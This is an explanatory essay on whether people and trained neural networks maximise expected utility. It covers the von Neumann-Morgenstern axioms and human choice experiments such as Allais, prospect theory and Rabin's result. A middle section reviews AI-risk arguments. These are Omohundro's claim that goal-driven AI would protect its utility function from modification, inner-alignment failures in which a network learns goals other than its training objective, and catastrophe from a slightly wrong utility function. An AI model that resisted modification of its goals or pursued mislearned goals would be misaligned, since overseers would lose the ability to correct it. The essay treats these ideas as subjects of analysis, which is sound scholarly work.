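# Do people and trained neural networks maximise expected utility?

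## What it means to maximise expected utility

Expected-utility theory describes an agent choosing under uncertainty. The agent gives every possible outcome of its actions a fixed value, weights each value by the probability of that outcome, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum. An agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a piece of software. The idea goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944 by deriving it from a short list of conditions on preferences.

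Philosophers mostly treat the theory as a standard for how people ought to choose, while economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the theory's wrong predictions about people don't settle whether people should follow it. Some writers on the risks of AI have also applied the theory descriptively to machines, because they think a sufficiently capable AI system would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Whether people fit the description, and whether trained neural networks do, are questions of fact, though the answers depend a good deal on what "fit" means.

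### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A preference compares two options. The notation A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B that it finds B strictly better, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent. Decision theorists disagree about what a preference is. Many economists take it to be simply a disposition to choose, whereas most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. An agent that has to pick between two options always picks one, so preferences in the economists' sense cannot have gaps, but the agent may have no judgement about how the options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world where two more people learn to read with one where two more people reach the age of sixty.

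A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents the agent's preferences. If lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk, and the probability of rain is 0.6. If they take it, they stay dry but have to carry it, whatever the weather, which has a utility of 5. If they leave it at home, they get wet if it rains (utility 0) and walk dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 5, and the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so someone who maximises expected utility takes it.

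The maximiser's choice can change even if the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same. If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it behind. Choices under risk therefore depend on the distances between the utilities as well as their ranking, and it is not obvious how an observer would determine those distances.

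Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, derived utilities from choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Setting them at 1 and 5 instead would put Bangkok at 4 and change none of her choices. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so it is meaningless to say that one agent's 4 is more than another agent's 0.75.

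Utility need not measure money, pleasure or self-interest. Bernoulli observed that it may be sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Suppose utility is the square root of wealth. Someone whose fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps it and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. For someone with a million ducats, buying gives a slightly higher expected utility than not buying. If the first man refuses the ticket and the second buys it, both are maximising expected utility with the same utility function. So neither caution about money nor generosity is evidence against the theory.

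### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern turned the problem round. Instead of starting from utilities, they asked what an agent's preferences must be like for such numbers to exist at all. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. Their conditions are these:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare everything with everything.
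2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. There are no cycles.
3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. However bad A is, a small enough chance of it is tolerable for the sake of C.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both options leaves their order alone.

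An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. People act as continuity requires when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, since a car might hit them, though few would say that they would accept any chance of death for $10. Independence is the axiom with the most famous violations, though it sounds harmless. It implies, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee, because the two gambles differ only in the case where the person wins a drink.

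By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M). Apart from the choice of zero and unit, u is unique. The proof constructs u as in the traveller's example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, each prize in a complicated lottery can be swapped for its equivalent, until the lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one. For the traveller, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is as good as a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff.

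Both directions of the "if and only if" are useful. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems of this form to check language models. If a model's answers violate the axioms, no utility function fits them, and if they satisfy the axioms, at least one does. Since continuity has no content for a finite list of options, Andrews uses related theorems for finite sets of choices. He also notes that coherence places no restriction on which objective fits, so a model could pass with a terrible one.

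The theorem takes probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In 1954, Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world. He proved that if a person's preferences over acts obey his longer list of axioms, they determine a unique probability function as well as utilities. For example, if someone would rather receive a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails, we can infer that she thinks heads is more likely.

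Real choosers are also noisy, and often answer the same question differently within minutes. Random-utility models, which *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) traces to Thurstone in 1927, allow for this by adding a random term ε to the value v of each option:

Pr(A chosen over B) = Pr(v(A) + ε(A) > v(B) + ε(B))

In the common logit version, with noise of unit size, the walker who values taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 4 takes it about 73% of the time. Such an agent is not strictly a maximiser, but it chooses the option with higher expected utility more often than not. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, count an agent as preferring A to B if it chooses A more than half the time. They also stress that noisy data cannot test the theory without some model of the noise, and the models differ in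 substance. If the noise is in the utilities of the outcomes, the agent has a proper expected-utility function at every moment, but if independent noise is added to the value of each lottery as a whole, it almost never does.

### Three meanings of "accurate model"

A researcher who calls expected-utility theory an accurate model of some system may be making any of three claims.

The as-if claim is that some utility function reproduces the system's choices, whatever goes on inside it. Milton Friedman and Savage defended the theory in roughly this sense in 1948. The predictive claim is that the theory forecasts the choices well enough for some purpose, despite its errors. The mechanistic claim is that the system computes something like expected utilities, compares them and acts on the result.

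Suppose the man in the umbrella example has never weighed one outcome against another and takes his umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 50%. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of rain, so a maximiser's threshold is also 50%. The as-if and predictive claims are both true of this man, but the mechanistic claim is false. If a heavier umbrella reduces the value of taking it to 3, a maximiser's threshold rises to 70% at once, while the man keeps using 50% until he learns a new rule. Knowing the mechanism can therefore help predict how a system will act in conditions that nobody has yet observed.

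Conversely, a system that computes expected utilities with sloppy arithmetic, or with values that drift through the day, will break the axioms and have no as-if representation. A person who violates independence in one choice out of fifty is not a maximiser, although the theory may predict the other forty-nine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from the as-if claim to the mechanistic one the Reality Condition. It reports that several authors object to this step because preferences that fit the theory also fit other descriptions, on which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility. Choices alone give no reason to favour one description over another. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that, by inference to the best explanation, the expected-utility description probably does uncover the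 beliefs and desires behind the preferences. That is a fair default, but a weak one when researchers can examine the agent's internal workings. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that someone who uses the theory to describe agents should treat utilities as psychologically real, but that the as-if reading is indispensable for saying how agents should choose. If he is right about description, brain recordings and studies of network internals bear directly on whether the theory is true of people and machines.

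### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Taken alone, the as-if claim can be empty. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the derivation in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any agent at all, and let its policy be the rule that fixes its next action a after each history h of what it has observed and done. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

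Over n steps the agent collects n points, and any agent that deviates collects fewer, so the agent maximises U. Because U is defined from the agent's policy, the same construction works for every policy. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that awards a point for each twitch.

This does not make the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem trivial, because the derivation involves no lotteries. Each action leads to one known history, so the continuity and independence axioms impose no constraint, and the utility function only has to rank the history that happened above those that did not. The theorem constrains choices more when the same outcomes recur in different gambles.

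Redescribing the outcomes has a similar effect. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If the outcomes are pieces of fruit, her preferences form a cycle. If they are "an apple when I could have had a banana" and so on, no outcome occurs twice, so there is no cycle. A finer description is sometimes more accurate, since winning nothing after turning down a sure prize may well feel worse than winning nothing in a game with poor odds. But every violation can be redescribed in this way, and if we always allow this, the theory rules out no behaviour.

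A test must therefore fix in advance what counts as an outcome. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money. On some days the robot earns $10 for twitching and nothing for standing still, and on other days the reverse. It twitches either way. The only utility function over those sums that fits its behaviour assigns them the same utility, so we can't use it to predict what the robot will do.

A list of outcomes can also be too coarse. Someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa in hot weather and cocoa to lemonade in cold weather will look inconsistent to an experimenter who records only the names of the drinks. Similarly, for machines, Shah notes that utilities over snapshots of the world leave out things people care about. A snapshot doesn't show whether somebody kept a promise, for example. Whether a system counts as a maximiser always depends on the list of outcomes, so it matters who drew up the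 list and when.

### Training objectives, rewards and learned goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Engineers choose a training objective, which is the quantity to improve, and an algorithm (usually some form of gradient descent) that changes the weights in small steps to improve it.

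Language models first learn by prediction. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did come next, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training lowers the average penalty over a very large body of text. Networks can also be trained by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The network makes a move in a game or writes an answer, and receives a score from a program that checks the answer, a human rater, or a second network that imitates human raters. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more probable in similar situations. Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that turns situations into actions or probabilities of actions. For a language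 model, the actions are pieces of text.

The reward is part of the training process, not the network's utility function, even though it scores outcomes and training pushes it up. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training is over, the network's output no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. An engineer could delete the program that computed the rewards and the network would act exactly as before.

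The reward also does not determine what the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for either. It may also have learned neither goal, only habits that worked in the training mazes. In some designs, what the network computes is more closely tied to reward. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, the network estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the agent typically takes the action with the highest estimate. That comes close to the mechanistic claim, but the estimates are learned and may be badly off in unfamiliar situations.

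Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises. A designer searches for a bottle cap shape that will keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The training algorithm is an optimiser. If the network it produces is also one, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the training objective.

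Outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the programmers want. It fails if the maze's designer wants the agent to leave the building but rewards it for reaching any door, including the door of a broom cupboard. Inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the goals the trained system comes to pursue. It fails if the agent learns to chase red things instead. The paper compares this second failure to human beings, who do not pursue what evolution selected them for, though that comparison is disputed.

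A mesa-optimiser need not be an expected-utility maximiser, because its search might not involve probabilities and its objective might change from one context to the next. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Conversely, the man with the 50% rule makes the same choices as a maximiser without searching.

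### What depends on the answer

Some well-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous assume that it will maximise expected utility. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with goals will come to express those goals as a utility function, maximise it, and protect it from modification. Another common argument is that a superintelligent system would appear to its makers to maximise expected utility, that they would get its utility function at least slightly wrong, and that pursuing even a slightly wrong function skilfully enough could end in catastrophe.

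Shah replies that every system can be described as maximising something, so the argument would imply that every system is catastrophic. A slightly wrong utility function over histories might only lead to someone stubbing a toe. The danger comes from systems that pursue goals in the world, and the axioms don't imply that a system has such goals. He does expect a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since such a function has to be fairly simple. The danger argument therefore needs something close to the mechanistic claim, or separate evidence that people will build goal-directed systems. Worry about the assumption is common, and in 2022 someone asked on a forum why the field focuses on maximisers.

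Some approaches to AI alignment also model people as approximately maximising expected utility, and treat a utility or reward function as an adequate record of what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises these approaches and proposes that AI systems could instead have preferences that are coherent within a particular task but that no overall utility function represents. The criticism of how these approaches model people can be tested directly by checking whether people's choices fit any utility function over the outcomes they face. If they don't, a system that infers one from their behaviour will be serving preferences that nobody has.

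## Choice experiments with people

Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people maximise expected utility, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles. The experimenter writes down the prizes and probabilities, and so decides what the outcomes are before anyone answers.

### Allais and Ellsberg

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that remain the best-known test of the independence axiom. In dollars, the first is between

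- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and the second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. If a maximiser chooses A over B, then

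u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she chooses D over C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three numbers are. A maximiser's caution about money is already included in u, so it can't explain the contradiction. In each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome ($1 million in the first pair, nothing in the second), and by independence this shared part should not affect her choice.

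The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version with smaller sums in 1979. They offered 72 people a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the chance of 2,500.

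They also found the common-ratio effect. Most people (80%) preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the 3,000 option in the first choice would also prefer it in the second.

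In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem for Savage's version of the theory, which uses the agent's own probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Offered $100 for drawing a colour they bet on, most people bet on red rather than black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow", where they know that 60 balls win. Under Savage's theory, the first choice implies that they think red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, which the theory does not allow for.

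### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, changes two things. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point (usually what they have now) instead of final wealth, and they weight outcomes by a distorted function of the probabilities. In the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, a gain or loss x has the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

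The 2.25 represents loss aversion: a loss counts for a little over twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weight on a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Tversky and Kahneman took these numbers from the median answers of 25 graduate students. When a gamble has several winning prizes, the best one gets the weight w of its own probability. Each lower prize gets w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better.

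Take a 10% chance of $25. The formula gives w(0.1) = 0.186, so the gamble is worth 0.186 × 25^0.88. The sure sum with the same value is 25 × 0.186^(1/0.88), or about $3.70. The same calculation for three related gambles gives these prices:

| Gamble | Expected value | Price under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 |
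| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 |

In this "fourfold pattern", people pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a gain and for insurance against an unlikely loss, but they avoid risk when a gain is likely and take risks to escape a likely loss. The first two prices, 3.70 and 16.99, don't by themselves violate the axioms, since an unusual S-shaped utility function with u(3.70) = 0.1 and u(16.99) = 0.9 would reproduce them. Allais's pairs are stronger evidence because no utility function reproduces those choices.

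Prospect theory reproduces Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais choices. Since w(0.99) is only 0.91, adding a 1% chance of nothing to a sure prize lowers its weight by about 9 percentage points, while reducing a 34% chance to 33% lowers the weight by only about half a point. With Allais's original prizes, which were in the millions, the 1992 parameter estimates give the wrong answer. They make $5 million worth about four times as much as $1 million, so a person should take gamble B. Tversky and Kahneman based these estimates on prizes of a few hundred dollars, so the failure may be due more to the estimates than to the form of the theory.

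### Rabin's calibration result

Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility also has trouble explaining ordinary caution. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss that wins her $11 or loses her $10, however rich or poor she was. The textbook explanation is that each extra dollar is worth a little less to her than the one before.

We can divide her possible wealth into blocks of $11. At any level of wealth, she refuses the bet only if the next $11 would add no more utility than the last $10. The last $10 add at most 10/11 as much utility as the last $11, because the extra dollar in the $11 is the one she values most. So each block adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the block below it.

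If the block just below her present wealth is worth 1 unit, all the blocks above it, without end, are worth at most

10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10 units.

The nine blocks below are worth at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸, or about 13.6 units. She must therefore refuse a coin toss that costs her $99 on tails, even if heads pays a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, though plenty of people refuse the small one.

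The result depends on her refusing the small bet at every level of wealth, and a defender of the theory can deny that she would. A defender can also treat gains and losses as the outcomes, and then the derivation fails. This keeps the axioms, but the same final bank balance now has a different utility depending on where she started, so an observer has to know her reference point to predict her choices. Loss aversion easily explains why she refuses the small bet. Under the 1992 estimates, a person who could lose $10 on a coin toss would need a possible gain of about $27 to accept it.

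### Large tests

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's small 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems showed the same pattern as in 1979, but 77% of the effects measured for a single problem in a single country were smaller than the originals. The reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, replicated least well. The one contrast that failed tested this effect with two gambles that each had a small chance of a gain or loss. People split almost evenly between the two gambles, whether the amounts were gains or losses.

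Ruggeri and colleagues also checked each person's answers for consistency. Expected utility could account for about 44% of them and prospect theory for 91%. A pair of choices like Allais's has four possible combinations of answers. Expected utility allows two of these, and prospect theory allows the same two plus the Allais pattern, so random answers would fit expected utility 50% of the time and prospect theory 75%. Prospect theory's 91% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and expected utility did slightly worse than random answers would on such pairs. Kahneman and Tversky chose the problems to expose expected utility's failures, so the 44% figure can't be used to estimate how often the theory fails in daily life.

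In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected online choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, generated by a computer rather than picked by hand. This was enough data for a neural network to find the best version of expected-utility theory and of prospect theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility function but had to weight it by the true probabilities. For prospect theory, it could also learn any function for weighting the probabilities. The best prospect theory predicted choices better than the best expected-utility theory, and a network with no such restrictions did better than both once it had enough data. People seemed to value a prize or a probability differently depending on what else was on offer. Peterson and colleagues captured most of this with a model that mixes two utility functions and two weighting functions, and varies the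 mix from problem to problem.

Some of that extra structure may come from participants' carelessness. Tobias Thomas and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the online participants chose close to 50:50 even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. A network trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices much better after Thomas and colleagues added noise to it. The comparison is still evidence against expected utility as a predictive model, since the theory predicted choices less well than its main rival even with a free choice of utility function, but it is weaker evidence for the mixture that predicted best.

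Budget experiments have given more support to the idea that people maximise something. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each. Each time, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, and the price of a dollar in each account varied between choices. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. If someone buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much, or more if the other would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one bundle is liked more than the next. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of such choices satisfies GARP exactly when the choices maximise some increasing utility function over the bundles.

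Suppose that on one screen the prices are $1 for the first account and $2 for the second, and a participant with $10 buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. On another screen the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. Each time, the bundle she bought on the other screen would have cost only $8, so she has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. The critical cost efficiency index measures the severity of this contradiction by the largest fraction of the budgets at which it disappears, which here is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

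The Dutch average was 0.88, far above what random choices produce, so most people are roughly consistent. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income and education. But GARP is a much weaker condition than the four axioms, and a person who obeys prospect theory can satisfy it. In the example, the participant bought more of the costlier account both times. No maximiser of expected utility would do this when the chances are equal and more money is better, but either purchase alone would satisfy GARP. Choi and colleagues ran a stricter test that also penalised this kind of purchase, and scores fell noticeably.

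In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues took pure prediction furthest with Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It could also predict choices in tasks with altered stories and in some new tasks. Critics doubt that we can learn anything from it about how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of digits far longer than any person can. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to give one fixed answer, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given in the original task. Centaur is still useful as a benchmark, because a simple theory that predicts much worse has missed some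 regularity in what people do. That regularity need not be a different kind of goal, since a model can gain accuracy by learning people's habits and lapses.

### How much is noise?

Defenders of expected utility argue that people have stable preferences that fit the axioms, but make mistakes in acting on them. Noise can reproduce some of the anomalies. For example, a maximiser with logit noise who prefers the sure 3,000 in the common-ratio problem by 2 units of expected utility chooses it 88% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the difference to half a unit, and she then chooses the safer option 62% of the time. If she faces both problems, she switches from safe to risky 33% of the time and from risky to safe only 7% of the time. An experimenter who compares those last two figures will wrongly conclude that she violates independence.

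We can test how much noise could explain by assuming only that it never makes anyone choose the option they like less more than half the time. If 80% of a group take the sure 3,000, at least 60% must actually prefer it, since the others would choose it at most half the time. If those 60% are maximisers, they also prefer the safer option in the second problem and would choose it at least half the time, so at least 30% of the group should choose it. Kahneman and Tversky observed 35%, so noise could in principle account for their common-ratio result. Their Allais result is harder to explain this way. In the first problem 82% took the sure sum, so by the same reasoning at least 32% should have taken the safer option in the second, but only 17% did.

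Newer experiments support the doubt about the common-ratio effect. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people online how large a prize would make each gamble as good as its alternative. Under common assumptions about noise, this method is less prone to bias than ordinary choices are. They found no systematic preference of the common-ratio kind, though the same people showed the usual effect in ordinary choices. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues (2022) gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies of the Allais pattern and called it fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version, and some other designs reverse it. This fragility helps the case for expected utility, but a reversed pattern also violates independence, so the fragility is a problem for prospect theory too.

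### Do people stand by their violations?

Savage gave the paradoxical answers to Allais's problem when he first saw it, then decided he had made an error and changed one of them. If most people would do the same, the axioms might describe how people want to choose, despite failing to describe their actual choices.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. They explained six axioms, using coloured circles to stand for gambles, and asked participants whether they wanted each axiom to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. About 85% let the axiom choose. Only about 10% did so for "control axioms" that reversed the conclusion, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should pick C over A. The participants then chose between real gambles, and those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often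 as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had endorsed, and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, or leave both as they were. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%.

The results were less encouraging for independence, the axiom that matters most here. Participants changed their gambles in 34% of violations, dropped the axiom in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. In an online follow-up, 500 people changed their gambles in 31% of their violations of independence and in 31% of their violations of its nonsensical opposite. A willingness to go along with whatever rule is on the screen therefore explains the online group's revisions as well as agreement with independence does.

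Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the control axioms, which they suspected of making the real ones look good by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and used gambles where a person might have a reason to break the axiom, such as avoiding regret. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and ended up rejecting the axiom. They could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so by mistake and 52% rejected at least one on purpose. The study covers a condition related to independence rather than the full axiom. In both experiments the researchers selected gambles likely to produce violations, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of everyday violations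 are mistakes. But the claim that people would generally obey the axioms if someone explained them looks too strong.

### Anomalies without risk

Oprea (2024) proposes a more radical version of the error theory in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. He described gambles as sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that hold $25 and 10 that are empty. If the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random, the set is a lottery. If the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, the set is worth $22.50 with certainty, and Oprea calls it a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery. A mirror has no risk, so anyone who values this one at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

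The 184 online participants in the main experiment made such mistakes in the same pattern as with lotteries. They overvalued the mirrors of long shots and undervalued those of likely gains, and did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). With students and stakes five times as high, these figures fell to 82% and 54%. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference is a response to the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

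Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no errors largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the fourfold pattern on its own. People who answer at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give an average answer near the middle, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing the 10% chance above the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

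Oprea replied in his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people went along. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory. The critics got their result by using medians. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the median as a better guide to what most people do, since a few large errors can move an average a long way. Both descriptions of the data are correct. More than half of the careful participants priced most of the mirrors correctly, and a minority made mistakes that tended in one direction. The two sides disagree about whether that minority's mistakes show what everyone does with real lotteries or whether the minority was just confused.

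A larger study supports the critics. For *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people on risky tasks and similar-looking tasks without risk, and checked whether each person had understood which was which. Among people who weren't confused, reluctance to take small bets and the common-ratio effect were robust in the risky tasks and much weaker in the riskless ones. Trouble with arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these two patterns. The result seems to conflict with the finding of McGranaghan and colleagues, two of whom are co-authors of the new paper. Most likely, the common-ratio effect does occur in people's choices, but whether it reflects a preference remains open.

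Oprea and his critics agree that careless answers can look like prospect theory, and this affects older work too. Tversky and Kahneman based their 1992 estimates on prices, and random answers push prices towards the fourfold pattern. In a choice between two options, random answers push the result towards 50:50, so they can't explain why 82% of people took the sure sum in one Allais problem and 83% took the gamble in the other.

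Even if Oprea is right, that does not make expected utility an accurate description of behaviour. People who misjudge what a sure payment is worth are not choosing the option with the highest expected utility, whatever they would want on reflection. Oprea writes in his *Reply to Data Colada* that prospect theory has always been a descriptive theory, and that it has never been clear exactly what it describes.

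### From choices to cognition

People may choose as a theory predicts without doing its calculations, like the man with the 50% umbrella rule. In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a rule for choosing between gambles that involves no weighing. A person using the rule first compares the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the biggest prize, takes the gamble with the better one. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes and, if those differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely. If neither difference is large enough, the person takes the gamble with the bigger top prize.

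In Kahneman and Tversky's first Allais problem, the worst outcome is 2,400 for the sure option and nothing for the gamble, so the rule predicts that people will take the sure option. In the second, the worst outcome of both gambles is nothing, and its probability differs by only one percentage point, so the rule predicts that people will choose the gamble that offers 2,500. Cumulative prospect theory makes the same two predictions by multiplying values and weights. Later experiments used gambles for which the rule and the theory make different predictions, and the results mostly contradicted the rule, but researchers can always write another rule that fits the data so far. Some researchers instead explain the anomalies as a sensible use of limited computing power.

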